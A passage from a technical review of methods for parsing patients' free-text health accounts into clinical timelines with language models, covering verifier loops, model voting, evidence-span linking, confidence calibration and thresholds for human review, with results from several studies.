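Here *p*(*y*ₜ) is the probability the model gives to token *t*. The weight *w*ₜ is zero for brackets and other formatting, and highest for the finer category. Training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(β[(s(*y*⁺) − s(*y*⁻)) − (s₀(*y*⁺) − s₀(*y*⁻))])

Here, s₀ is the score from the model before this round, β controls how strongly the difference counts, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model separates right from wrong answers more widely than it did before the round. That gap can widen even while the right answer becomes less probable, so the researchers added a penalty for correct tokens whose probability drops too low.

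Without the weights and the penalty, the standard method lowered the smallest model's F1 for broad categories from 77.0 to 70.2. The full method, which includes both, raised it to 81.4. The largest model gained only 0.6 to 1.6 points on the three measures, and the smallest gain is about the size of the variation between training runs. The largest model also still missed about a fifth of the finer labels.

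### A generator and a verifier

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a second step that checks its work. *CRAFT* (He, Arif and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of check in a loop to put symptoms in order. The software starts with a written report and a list of the symptoms, so it does not have to find them. It groups symptoms that occurred around the same time and puts the groups in chronological order.

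1. The generator, a language model, proposes a sequence of buckets.
2. A simple program puts the proposal into a standard format.
3. The verifier awards one point for each of five things: a valid list that runs from earliest to latest, a separate final group for symptoms the report never mentions, every symptom used exactly once, simultaneous symptoms grouped together, and an order that fits the time cues in the text.
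4. If the proposal earns at least three points, the software accepts it. Otherwise the verifier writes feedback and the generator tries again, for up to four rounds. If no proposal passes, the software returns the last one.

In one report, a woman could not sleep on 20 February 2021 and had a muscle disorder, shingles and memory loss that month. GPT-4.1 first grouped the shingles and the memory loss together, which scored two points. The verifier's feedback was that the text did not clearly describe them as simultaneous. The second proposal separated them, which matched the reference exactly and scored three points.

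A perfect timeline therefore only just passed, and a bad one might pass too. Three of the five points are mostly for bookkeeping, so a proposal could earn them even if it put symptoms in the wrong groups and the wrong order.

He and colleagues tested the loop on MedTempo, a collection of 5,347 reports of suspected reactions to COVID-19 vaccines. Patients, health professionals and manufacturers all submit such reports, so only some are in a patient's own words. GPT-4o mini drafted the reference timelines and two annotators reviewed them. In the process, the researchers excluded the 11% of reports whose timing was too ambiguous. Patients often write ambiguously about time, so the scores probably overstate the software's accuracy. The test used the 3,166 reports in which new symptoms clearly followed earlier ones.

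The table shows how often each model got the whole timeline exactly right.

| Model | Without verifier | With verifier | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26.3% | 35.6% | +9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.7% | 28.0% | +7.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 14.4% | 20.9% | +6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% | 37.1% | −0.7 |

Only GPT-4.1 made much use of repeated feedback, and nearly all of its gain came in the second round. Llama and MedGemma improved mainly because the loop fixed format violations. After that, the verifier usually accepted their answers without improving the order.

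In the study by He and colleagues, Claude, the strongest model, did slightly worse with the verifier. The verifier kept rejecting nearly correct first drafts, and the revisions introduced new errors. Claude's first draft from a different prompt had the highest overall score in the study, 40.4%, but the score fell to 35.7% after up to four rounds of feedback. A checker can evidently make results worse when it is less reliable than the model it checks.

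Even the best setup made at least one error in most timelines. Exact match is a harsh measure, because one misplaced symptom makes the whole timeline count as wrong, but clinicians also read the timeline as a whole.

### A vote among several models

When several models vote, no single model has to act as the judge. Poser and colleagues combined Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and o3-mini, from three different companies. Each model filled in 18 fields for each of the 30 multiple sclerosis reports, producing 540 values per model. The researchers kept a value when at least two models agreed on it. All the models disagreed with one another in only three cases.

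The vote got 36 values wrong (6.7%), compared with 52 (9.6%) for o3-mini, the best single model. The researchers considered only 8 of the 36 to be real errors of content, or 1.48% of all values. Most of the others were small differences in dates or defensible readings of the report. By the same standard, neurology specialists made 11 errors. The researchers had refined their prompt on these 30 reports, so the error rate on new ones would probably be higher.

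Voting works best when models make different mistakes. If each of three models is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

The three models were wrong on 10.5% of values on average. If their errors were independent, at least two models would be wrong on 3.1% of values, or about 17 of the 540. The majority vote would be wrong even less often, because two wrong models would also have to give the same wrong value to win. The vote was actually wrong on 36 values, more than twice as many, so the models must have shared many of their errors.

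The number of errors in individual fields shows where voting helped:

| Field | Claude | Gemini | o3-mini | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last brain scan | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Current immunotherapy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Previous immunotherapies | 12 | 12 | 6 | 7 |

The models tended to get different scan dates wrong, so the vote removed most of those errors. It removed none of the errors for current immunotherapy. The vote did slightly worse than o3-mini alone for previous immunotherapies, which can happen when two models outvote a third that is right.

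Voting does not correct errors that models share because of a common cause, such as an ambiguous report or an unclear prompt. The first version of the prompt did not make clear enough that the researchers wanted the names of active substances, and each of these three models made between 9 and 12 errors on current immunotherapy. Once the prompt listed the substances and their trade names, each model made two. Voting could not have substituted for that change to the prompt. In the lupus account, all three models might take "last spring" to mean 2026, but their agreement would not be evidence that the patient meant 2026.

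Voting is also harder for a timeline than for a form, because the software would first have to match events across the three models. One model might list the prednisone as a single course while another splits it in two. A two-thirds rule would discard any event that only one model listed, which would remove some fabrications but cause more omissions.

### When the checker has a blind spot

A verifier is useful only if it detects the errors the generator makes. In CliniCIRCA, Zhang and colleagues tested a model judge on clinicians' discharge summaries rather than patients' accounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted 15,891 events with time labels from 52 summaries. The researchers calibrated a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, against expert scores and then used it to judge the events. Human annotators, guided by clinicians, also checked every event.

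The humans found 608 errors in the time labels and the judge found 602, but they often flagged different events. In 175 cases, the humans found that something in the timeline was tied to a date without good reason. Of these, 151 were drugs the patient was already taking before admission, and 24 were demographic facts. The judge missed 169 of the 175. It also flagged 200 events that the humans had not, mostly over the range or precision of a date.

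In a generator and verifier loop, this judge would have accepted nearly all of those unwarranted dates, however many rounds the loop ran. This is a serious weakness for patients' accounts, where phrases like "maybe 2019" and "in my late twenties" can easily lead to the same mistake. More detailed instructions might not help much either, because the scoring guide already listed over-specific labels as an error and included demographics among the facts that should have no date.

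Errors that the judge misses can also affect the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11 candidates largely on the judge's scores, and the top three averaged 4.94, 4.93 and 4.92 out of 5. Gemini also ranked first on a separate measure, the overlap of medical concepts with the source, but that measure doesn't cover dates.

The judge had the opposite problem with prose summaries of the timelines, flagging 262 errors of which the annotators upheld 39. In one summary it flagged 100 and they upheld 5. The annotators worked from the judge's list, so this comparison reveals false alarms but not missed errors. Still, the judge ranked the summaries by number of errors much as the annotators did (rank correlation 0.77, where 1 is perfect). Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a judge can help decide which outputs to review first, but that its error counts are not measurements.

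Developers will be tempted to use judges for measurement because human checking is slow and the accuracy target is strict. To show with 95% confidence that a parser makes fewer than one error in 310 events, people would have to check about 930 independent events and find no errors.

### Rules that a program can check

Supporters of the accuracy view can reply that a language model doesn't have to do all the checking. CliniCIRCA's scoring guide includes the rule "An event whose text contains no date is never [EXACT]." A short program could enforce this rule consistently by searching each event's text for a date. It would not catch all 175 unwarranted dates, because a date can be labeled approximate even if the text contains no date. To catch the others, a program could look for the heading under which many discharge summaries list the drugs a patient took at home.

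Patients' accounts rarely have headings, but a parser that also returned the evidence span for each event would allow other rules:

- Reject a date that gives a day or month if the span contains nothing to support it.
- If the span contains "maybe" or "about", require the uncertainty to appear in the notes.
- Send back any Diagnosis whose span mentions a relative.
- Reject an end date that comes before the start date.

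In the lupus example, these rules would catch the prednisone that starts on 1 January 2019 and the clot listed as the patient's own diagnosis. They would miss a course of prednisone that starts and ends in 2019, because those dates are possible. They would also raise false alarms, for instance when a patient writes that her mother drove her to the appointment where she got her diagnosis.

The other weaknesses have partial remedies too. Developers can adjust a verifier's threshold to suit the model, or drop the verifier when a strong model does better alone. Newer models also outperform those in these studies and should make fewer errors of most kinds. None of these remedies can recover information that the patient left out. Given a phrase such as "last spring", even a perfect parser could only mark the year as uncertain.

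## The case for tying every event to the patient's own words

On the lupus patient's timeline, the entry "Prednisone, 2019 to spring 2026" looks like a fact from a pharmacy record. A clinician who could see the patient's original sentence, with its "maybe 2019" and "last spring", would know what to ask. People who favour linking want every event linked to its evidence span, the exact words in the account that produced it. They expect even very accurate parsers to make some errors.

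### What disappears between the account and the list

A reader of the list cannot see which words produced an event, which sentences produced none, or how everyday words became clinical ones. For example, the mother's "clot" might have been in a leg, a lung or the brain, but the title "Deep vein thrombosis" would place it in a leg. The list also doesn't distinguish the parser's guesses from the patient's statements. The prednisone's SpecificConcern field contains "Lupus", just as it would if the patient had said what the drug was for.

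The reader also can't tell whether the same account would give the same list of events tomorrow. Software that picks at random among a model's likely tokens can return different events on each run. Developers can reduce this variation by always taking the most probable token, but switching models still changes the result. In *A Large Language Model Based Pipeline for Review of Systems Entity Recognition*, Nghiem, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had four models extract symptoms and diseases from the same 24 clinical notes, in which annotators had marked 340 items. One model missed 27 of them and another missed 80. The model that missed the fewest also returned the largest number of superfluous or reworded items (95).

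In *HealthTale*, Smith and colleagues list "less transparency between the input and output" among the challenges of using a language model to turn free text into structured data. Their schema has no field for the passage that supports each event, and patients bring clinicians the timeline rather than the original account. The three clinicians who reviewed timelines drew conclusions about the patients themselves, such as how well the patients understood their condition and whether they focused on symptoms or treatment. Some of these impressions may have come from the model, which writes the titles and notes and decides how to divide a story into events.

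### Doccurate and the original text

The case for linking is older than today's language models. *Doccurate* (Sultanum, Singh and colleagues, 2018) described a program that gives doctors an overview of long hospital records. The program used an existing tool, cTAKES, to tag medical terms in the notes. cTAKES had scored an F1 of between 0.715 and 0.824 in earlier tests, and the researchers wanted to see how doctors would cope with its frequent mistakes.

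The program has six goals: preserve the original text, foster appropriate trust in the automated output, show information at several levels of detail, let doctors customise the display, show how problems develop over time, and let doctors follow one problem across the whole record. The argument for linking rests on the first two. Doctors regard clinical notes as medical evidence, so the program keeps the notes whole instead of replacing them with a summary. Because no tool will be right every time, doctors also need a way to judge how much to rely on it.

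Doccurate's timeline shows the tagged terms. A doctor can open a term to see snippets from around each mention, then click a snippet to reach that passage in the notes. Clicking a term in the notes shows which medical code the tool assigned to it and why it appears where it does in the timeline.

Five residents and one physician tried the tool on records of about 300 documents each, and all six found mistakes. It had tagged "PCP", meaning primary care provider, as a type of pneumonia, and it had picked out "chest pain" from "no chest pain". Both mistakes are clear from the surrounding text.

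The doctors' opinions were mixed. One said he would "never trust the system 100%" and another said that doctors "still have to read the note". Four of the six said the system did not make them faster overall, and two wanted a shorter path to verification. Still, after the last task they gave an average rating of 5.5 out of 7 to the statement that the system provided useful information despite its mistakes. Sultanum and colleagues count the doctors' caution as a success because they wanted trust to match the system's reliability, but they did not measure what share of the errors the doctors caught.

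Checking a patient's account should be easier than checking a hospital record because there is less to search. Each story in HealthTale was a single text that yielded about 16 events, whereas the doctors in Doccurate had hundreds of documents to search.

### The account as the record

A stronger version of this view is that the patient's account should remain the record, and the events should serve only as an index to it. A wrong event could then send a reader to the wrong passage, but the account would remain intact. Nghiem and colleagues take a similar position on clinicians' notes, calling the original note "the most authoritative and context-accurate source of truth".

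A clinic would store the account unaltered and attach to each event its evidence span, the model version and the date of the run. It could later parse the same account with a better model and replace the old list, because nobody would have treated that list as the patient's history. The account would also preserve the patient's hedges and the order in which they told their story. All six doctors in the Doccurate study found that a timeline of terms was limited in conveying the patient's story. One needed to read an entire discharge summary to understand it, although another pieced together a long history of alcohol abuse from terms such as "alcohol withdrawal" and "delirium tremens".

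The position is harder to maintain once other software uses the events. A program that checks for drug interactions would read the Medication entries without looking up the sentences behind them, and busy clinicians may do the same. An event that the patient adds by hand also has no evidence span unless the software adds her new words to the account.

### From a quotation to highlighted text

To link an event to the account, a developer could ask the model for a position, such as "characters 49 to 71". Models are unreliable at this. They process text as tokens rather than characters, and Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, notes that they miscount positions and invent spans. A wrong position also looks just like a right one, whereas a program can check a copied phrase by searching for it. Guan's software, which summarises news articles, divides the work between the model and an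 ordinary program:

1. The model returns each claim with a verbatim quotation that supports it, and gives no position.
2. The program searches the source for the exact quotation.
3. If it finds none, it ignores differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation and looks for the closest match. It accepts the best candidate if the similarity is at least 0.85.
4. If no candidate is close enough, it discards the claim.

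In a parser for patients' accounts, the interface would then highlight the matching words whenever a reader selected the event.

The similarity measure counts *d*, the number of single characters that someone would have to insert or delete to turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − *d* / (length of the first text + length of the second)

Suppose a model quotes the lupus patient's last sentence as "They found anything on the scan", dropping "never". Restoring the original takes six inserted characters, which gives a similarity of 1 − 6/68, or about 0.91, so the program would accept the quotation despite the missing negation. An interface should therefore display the patient's own sentence and never the model's copy.

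Guan tested the method on 1,000 groups of news articles, mainly with Claude Opus 4.8. The program matched 88% of the quotations exactly and another 9% approximately, and discarded the other 3%. About 4% pointed to the wrong occurrence of a repeated phrase. With Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, the program matched about 90% of the quotations instead of 97%.

Comparing characters works poorly when a model rewords the source. For example, models that Nghiem and colleagues tested turned "concern about her skin" into "skin concern". Their program takes every run of words in the relevant part of the note, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the run closest in meaning to the model's phrase. For the 41-word lupus account, it would compare 41 × 42 / 2 = 861 runs. This step reduced the models' exact-match error rates from 24–39% to 17–26%. Part of the gain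 comes from scoring, because reworded items had previously counted as errors.

But this program always picks a phrase from the note. If a model invented a symptom, the program would attach it to the most similar phrase and make the fabrication look well sourced. A parser that used this method would need a minimum similarity, like Guan's.

### The lupus account with its links

A parser that returned a quotation with each event might produce this list from the lupus account:

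| Event | Quotation | What the quotation leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lupus diagnosed, 2016 | "diagnosed with lupus in my late twenties" | The exact year |
| Mother's blood clot | "My mum had a clot once" | When, and where in the body |
| Divorce | "after the divorce" | When |
| Prednisone, 2019 to spring 2026 | "Started prednisone after the divorce, maybe 2019, came off it last spring" | Which spring, and what the drug was for |
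| Joint pain, Current | "The joint pain never really went away" | When it began, and whether lupus causes it |
| Scan | "They never found anything on the scan" | When, and which part of the body |

Of the twelve kinds of error described earlier, only an omission leaves no event to check. Most of the others would be obvious from the quotation. For example, if the parser recorded a mother's clot as the patient's own diagnosis, the words "My mum had a clot once" would appear beside it.

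The matching program would catch far fewer errors without a reader. It would reject the quotation "prednisone 10 mg daily" because those words are not in the account, but it would accept a 10 mg dose that came with the genuine quotation "Started prednisone", which mentions no dose.

### Real quotations that fall short

Current models usually quote accurately but often quote too little. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 synthetic questions about American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They told the models to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked whether each quotation was in the source, and a language model judged whether the quotations fully supported the claim. The judge's verdicts closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 70 claims.

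The table shows five of the models. The last column adds the claims whose missing evidence another model found elsewhere in the sections the first model had read.

| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims fully supported by quotation | Supported after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
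| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Eleven of the 14 models attached verbatim quotations to over 90% of their claims, but none fully supported more than 78.3% of them. There were only two outright contradictions across all the models. When a claim lacked full support, the quotation usually covered part of it but left out a detail. For instance, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning the 12 weeks. Longer claims had less support, although length did not explain all the differences between models. Most models improved when Zhang and colleagues told them explicitly that the quotations must support every point, but a gap remained.

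Answering questions from guidelines is a different task from parsing a patient's account, so these percentages don't carry over. The same weakness is likely to appear, though, because each event combines several claims. A quotation can easily support the claim that something happened without supporting what type of event it was, when it began and ended, or which health problem it belongs to.

Parsers also have to fill in what patients leave unsaid. To put events on a timeline, a parser may need to replace "it" in "came off it" with "prednisone", or add a year to "last spring". Guan's software likewise adds missing names, times and places so that each claim makes sense on its own, and it made errors when doing so in 12% of cases. About 90% of the claims were fully supported by their own quotations.

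Even a genuine quotation can mislead. The words "had a clot once" appear in the lupus account and suggest that the patient had a clot. "Found anything on the scan" is also genuine and can also be misread. Highlighting the whole sentence rather than just the quoted words would prevent both misreadings.

### Reading the links from the model's attention

Developers can also find the source of an event without asking for a quotation. As a language model writes each token, it computes attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, use these weights to trace the sentences of a clinical summary back to the source. For each output token *t*, their method averages the weights across all parts of the model to get a single weight *a*ₜ(*i*) for each source token *i*. It then adds up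 the weights within each source sentence *S*:

*A*ₜ(*S*) = Σ *a*ₜ(*i*), over all tokens *i* in *S*

The method assigns each output token to the source sentence with the highest total. It then links a summary sentence to every source sentence that received at least a set share of the summary sentence's tokens.

On doctor-patient conversations, the links had F1 scores of 88 with a general-purpose model and 94 with a medically trained one. On radiology reports, the scores were 92 and 97. When asked to cite their own sources, the same models scored between 29 and 42, not far above random guessing. Both models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and they had to cite sentences rather than quote them, so the result is weak evidence of how well larger models quote.

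Yan and colleagues caution that attention is correlational. A model can draw on the right sentence and still misreport it. Among summary sentences with exactly the right links, the source fully supported 58% of those written by the general-purpose model and 63% of those written by the medical one. Claude Opus 4.6 produced both the reference links and the judgments of support, so these figures also depend on its accuracy.

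Weak attention to any one sentence can be a sign of fabrication, but its reliability depends on the model. Given a randomly chosen supported sentence and a randomly chosen unsupported one, the medical model's attention scores rank the two correctly 77% of the time, compared with 59% for the general-purpose model and 50% by chance.

The method also needs the model's attention weights, which companies that offer their models only as an online service generally do not release. HealthTale uses such a service, so for now quotations are more practical for parsers like it. PVminerLLM's F1 of 87 for evidence spans suggests that developers can train a model to produce them.

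### Dates that rest on several sentences

A single quotation is often not enough to support a date. The year of the lupus diagnosis depends on both "late twenties" and the date of birth, which the patient typed into a separate form. HealthTale's *Early* value depends on the order of the whole story, so no one sentence can support it. If the patient had written that the scan was the year after her diagnosis, a reader would need that sentence, the one about the diagnosis, and her date of birth to check the scan's date.

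A parser could return a separate quotation for each field of an event. For a calculated date, the interface could also show how "late twenties" and a birth date of March 1988 give a range of 2015 to 2018. A clinician would then see that the software, not the patient, supplied the year 2016.

Finding all the evidence is difficult. In Guan's test on statements supported by two or more news articles, the software found 64% of the supporting sources, compared with 38% for an earlier method that linked each sentence to selected passages. Part of the improvement came from grouping equivalent claims from different articles. Grouping would help when a patient mentions the same event twice, but not when she describes the event in one sentence and gives the clue to its date in another.

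### Text that yielded no event

A more serious limitation of links is that a reader can follow them only from events on the list. If the parser omits the mother's clot, a clinician can check every remaining event against its quotation and find nothing wrong.

Supporters of linking reply that once the program has located every quotation, it can mark the parts of the account that no event used. In this example, "My mum had a clot once" would be marked as the only unused sentence, so a clinician could see the omission without comparing the whole account with the list of events.

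The omitted divorce is harder to catch. The quotation for the prednisone includes "after the divorce", so the program would count those words as used. Longer quotations support more of an event's details, but they also cover more of the text and can hide omissions. Separate quotations for each field would help, because the program could then mark "after the divorce" as a phrase that dates the prednisone but has no event of its own.

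Marking unused text would also produce false alarms. Patients' accounts contain greetings, asides and repetitions that should yield no event, and a reader who finds mostly these may stop looking. The closest precedent is Doccurate's "Other" collection, which lists every tagged term outside the doctor's filters. One doctor appreciated it, but the group as a whole made little use of it. The collection also could not show terms that the tagging tool had missed, whereas marking unused text would show anything the parser had skipped entirely.

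### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians ask for links, but less often than they ask for saved time. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) showed a year of synthetic data on activity, sleep and blood pressure to 16 professionals in cardiac rehabilitation and exercise counselling, who reviewed some of it with summaries by a language model and some without. Fifteen said the summaries reduced information overload or helped them make sense of the data.

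One participant suggested letting users click on a summary to go to the matching information in the chart. Pakianathan and colleagues used this idea to recommend that clicking a sentence should highlight the data behind it. Another participant noticed that a summary had assigned a person a stage of high blood pressure even though the readings were outside that stage's cut-off points. Others wanted a warning that a summary might be wrong, or wanted to choose what it focused on.

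Several participants read the summaries first and used them to find particular charts to check. One said that after reading a summary, "my eyes would be more focused on confirming it". Checking an event against a patient's sentence is harder than checking a number against a chart, so this habit may not carry over to timelines.

Precise links make checking faster, at least for paid annotators. Guan timed three of them as they judged whether the cited text supported each claim. They averaged 31 seconds per claim when the software cited a whole passage, 14 seconds with an earlier method that cited shorter spans, and 9 seconds with Guan's method. At those speeds, checking a 16-event timeline would take about eight minutes with whole passages and under two and a half with Guan's spans. Even the shorter time is a considerable part of a first appointment, and clinicians may not choose to spend it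 on checking.

HealthTale's patients can bring a printed timeline, but readers can't click an event on paper to see the patient's words behind it. A printed version would need a number beside each event and a copy of the account with the same numbers in the margin.

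## The case for showing uncertainty and passing doubtful events to a person

At HealthTale's error rate, a clinician who checks every event against the patient's words will read about 26 correct events for each wrong one. Few clinicians have time for that during a first appointment. People who favour showing uncertainty therefore want the parser to mark the events most likely to be wrong, so that a clinician, nurse or trained reviewer can spend their time on those and accept the rest. This works as long as most of the parser's errors are among the events it marks.

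### Two kinds of uncertainty

When the lupus patient writes "maybe 2019", she isn't sure of the year herself. Even a perfect parser should return an uncertain date, such as "about 2019", and a reviewer who went back to the account would learn nothing more. When the patient writes "last spring", she almost certainly knows which spring she means. The doubt about whether it was 2025 or 2026 comes from interpreting her words, so a person should check the year before it goes on the timeline.

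| The patient's words | What is uncertain | What the parser should do |
|---|---|---|
| "maybe 2019" | Her memory of the year | Keep the "maybe" |
| "in my late twenties" | The year, within a known range | Record 2015 to 2018 |
| "last spring" | Which year she means | Propose 2026 and mark it for review |
| "after the divorce, maybe 2019" | Whether the year belongs to the drug or the divorce | Mark it for review |
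| "the scan" | The body part, which she never mentions | Record it as unknown |

A single confidence score doesn't show why a detail is uncertain. If the parser gives the year 2019 a score of 0.6, a clinician can't tell whether the patient hedged or the sentence was ambiguous. HealthTale's schema has no date value for "about 2019" that would separate the two.

A parser also has to distinguish "the patient didn't say" from "the patient said no". In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) had a model label each fact in 1,200 synthetic emergency notes as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then worked out the patient's risk category and asked a simulated clinician about unknown facts that could change it. This method put 0.1% of patients in too low a category, compared with 8.5% when the code treated every missing finding as normal. A parser would make the same mistake if it recorded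 "no fever" for the lupus patient, who doesn't mention fever.

Models differ widely in what they do when information is incomplete. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three recent models 200 descriptions of synthetic patients, each containing between a quarter and all of the facts on file. A model could make a diagnosis, ask for another fact or hand the case to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 cases, at least two models chose differently. Qwen 3.8 asked for more information in half of the cases where it had already seen all the facts on file. Nobody had established the best choice for each case, and diagnosis is harder than reading a date. Still, the disagreement is a reason for developers to write rules for each kind of uncertainty instead of leaving the choice to the model.

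### Where a confidence score comes from

A confidence score is a number meant to show how likely an extracted value is to be right. Developers can get one from the probabilities that a model computes as it writes. For a value of *T* tokens, the software averages their logarithms:

mean log-probability = (1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ)

If the model gives "2026" a probability of 0.7 and "2025" a probability of 0.3, a score based on these probabilities reflects a real ambiguity about the year. But the score also drops when there are several good ways to write the same thing, such as "Joint pain" and "Painful joints". Some companies also don't release these probabilities. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, could not get them for GPT-5.

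A simpler method is to prompt the model for a confidence score with each event. This works with any model and requires almost no extra computation. However, the model generates the score as text, so it may not match the token probabilities. In one of Tahermazandarani and colleagues' tests, Llama 3's stated confidence averaged 97%, while the average probability of its chosen answers was 28%.

Developers can also run the same account through the parser several times, with some randomness, and measure how often the runs agree. An event date that appears in four of five runs gets a score of 0.8. Unlike in voting to improve accuracy, the level of agreement matters more here than the winning answer. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* describes an early test with 41 runs per medical exam question, in which accuracy rose to 82.5% when the model withheld the 45% of answers with the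 least agreement. But repeated runs can't reveal a misreading that the model makes every time, and five runs allow only six possible scores.

The most elaborate option is to train a separate classifier. People mark a sample of extracted values as right or wrong, and software computes several signals for each value. The classifier learns to estimate from those signals the probability that a value is right. It might learn, for example, that a low token probability matters more for a date than for a title.

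### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the parser is right. Of all the events that score 0.9, about 90% should be correct. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. Software sorts *n* events into bins *B*ₘ by score and compares each bin's average score with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (|*B*ₘ| / *n*) × |accuracy(*B*ₘ) − average score(*B*ₘ)|

Suppose a model assigns 80 events a confidence of 0.95 and gets 76 of them (95%) right, but assigns another 20 a confidence of 0.90 and gets only 14 (70%) right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04.

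A score used to choose events for review has to be well calibrated and also rank wrong events below right ones. A parser that is right 96% of the time could give every event a score of 0.96. Its calibration error would be zero, but a reviewer could not use the scores to decide which events to check.

How closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy seems to depend on the task. Vera Zúñiga found a calibration error of only 0.014 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, found an error of 0.278 for GPT-5 mini, which had to decide which changes in a cancer patient's drugs counted as a new line of treatment. The model rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for 96% of its decisions. The researchers multiplied each patient's confidence scores together to get a single score, so the two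 calibration errors are not strictly comparable.

The tasks also differed in difficulty. Vera Zúñiga's synthetic notes stated their facts exactly, whereas Oni and colleagues' model often had to infer why a doctor had changed a treatment. Patients' accounts call for both kinds of reading, because a model can take the name "prednisone" directly from the text but has to infer the drug's link to lupus.

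Models' confidence scores were also poor in other tasks that require judgment. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) tested models that chose studies for literature reviews, and the models that found the most relevant studies were often among the worst calibrated. Adding a second model as a critic improved calibration. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, a model judged which drugs patients could stop taking. Its confidence never fell below 54%, even when it was wrong, so withholding its least confident recommendations helped only slightly.

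*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) found that the reliability of uncertainty scores varies with the clinical specialty and the type of question. A parser may therefore need a different threshold for drugs than for dates.

### Choosing a threshold

In selective prediction, software accepts values that score at or above a threshold *τ* and sends the rest to a person. Two quantities describe the result:

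coverage(*τ*) = accepted events / all events

selective risk(*τ*) = wrong accepted events / accepted events

Suppose a parser returns 1,000 events, of which 40 are wrong, and the software flags the 100 with the lowest scores. If those 100 include 24 of the errors and a reviewer corrects them all, 16 errors remain, all in the other 900 events. Coverage is 90%, and the selective risk, the error rate among the unflagged events, is 1.8%. Flagging 100 events at random would catch about four errors and leave the error rate among the rest at about 4%.

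The next table varies the threshold. The figures are invented, but they follow a typical pattern in which each additional flag catches less.

| Events flagged | Flags per 16-event timeline | Errors caught | Errors left | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 4.0% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 16 | 24 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 24 | 16 | 1.8% |
| 200 | 3.2 | 31 | 9 | 1.1% |
| 400 | 6.4 | 36 | 4 | 0.7% |

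About one in three of the first 50 flags points to an error, compared with only one in 40 of the last 200. Checking 400 flags would still leave four errors per 1,000 events, slightly more than the rate of about 3.2 per 1,000 that would keep 95% of 16-event timelines free of errors.

In Vera Zúñiga's study, the trade-off was much steeper. The system asked the clinician to confirm any value that scored below a threshold and could affect the patient's risk category. With a threshold of either 0.8 or 0.95, it asked for about 18 confirmations across 1,200 cases and caught 9 errors. Raising the threshold to 0.99 caught 19 errors but required about 989 confirmations, or roughly 97 more for each additional error. A clinic can't predict such jumps without testing the thresholds on its own data.

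The threshold should also depend on the consequences of an error. A check is worth making when

(1 − *c*) × *L* > *r*

where *c* is a calibrated confidence score, *L* is the harm from leaving an error in place and *r* is the cost of the check. A possible blood clot would then justify a check at a much higher score than the date of a house move. Vera Zúñiga's code applied a similar principle by asking only about unknowns that could change the risk category. It asked 0.92 questions per case, compared with 1.78 when it asked about everything missing, and accuracy was 99.4% either way. A timeline is harder to prioritise because it doesn't lead to one fixed decision, but a parser could still use stricter thresholds for diagnoses and medications than for life events.

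### Combining the signals

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested how well different signals identify errors in values that GPT-4o extracted from scanned invoices. The model read each invoice in two ways. In one, it looked for a value for each field, which can lead it to invent values for missing fields. In the other, it listed the values it found in the document, which can lead it to miss less prominent ones. A classifier combined 40 signals, including token probabilities, agreement between the two readings and scan quality.

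In the table, ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Average selective risk is the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, and lower is better.

| Signal | ROC AUC | Average selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.705 | 0.145 |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.146 |
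| Agreement over five runs | 0.744 | 0.138 |
| Classifier using token signals | 0.880 | 0.076 |
| Classifier using scan-reading signals | 0.896 | 0.079 |
| Classifier using all signals | 0.928 | 0.043 |

The full classifier's average selective risk was 70% lower than that of mean token probability. Running the model five times reduced it by only about 5% and took five times as much computation. Kumar also recalibrated the classifier's scores on a separate sample. This cut the calibration error from 0.199 to 0.034 but hardly changed the AUC, so the scores became more accurate as probabilities but little better at identifying which events were wrong.

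Some of the strongest signals came from how legible the scan was. Typed patient accounts aren't scanned, so the classifier that used only token signals is a better guide to what a parser for them might achieve. It still did far better than the plain average of the token probabilities, probably because it also used features such as the least likely token and the spread of the probabilities.

One of Kumar's headline results, 99.1% accuracy when the software accepts 80% of the values, can't be right. Only 73.3% of all the values were correct, so even if the software ranked them perfectly, its accuracy could be no more than 73.3 / 80, or about 92%. Because of this error and the small test set of 267 values, the ordering of the methods is more believable than the exact size of the gains.

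### Learning from reviewers' corrections

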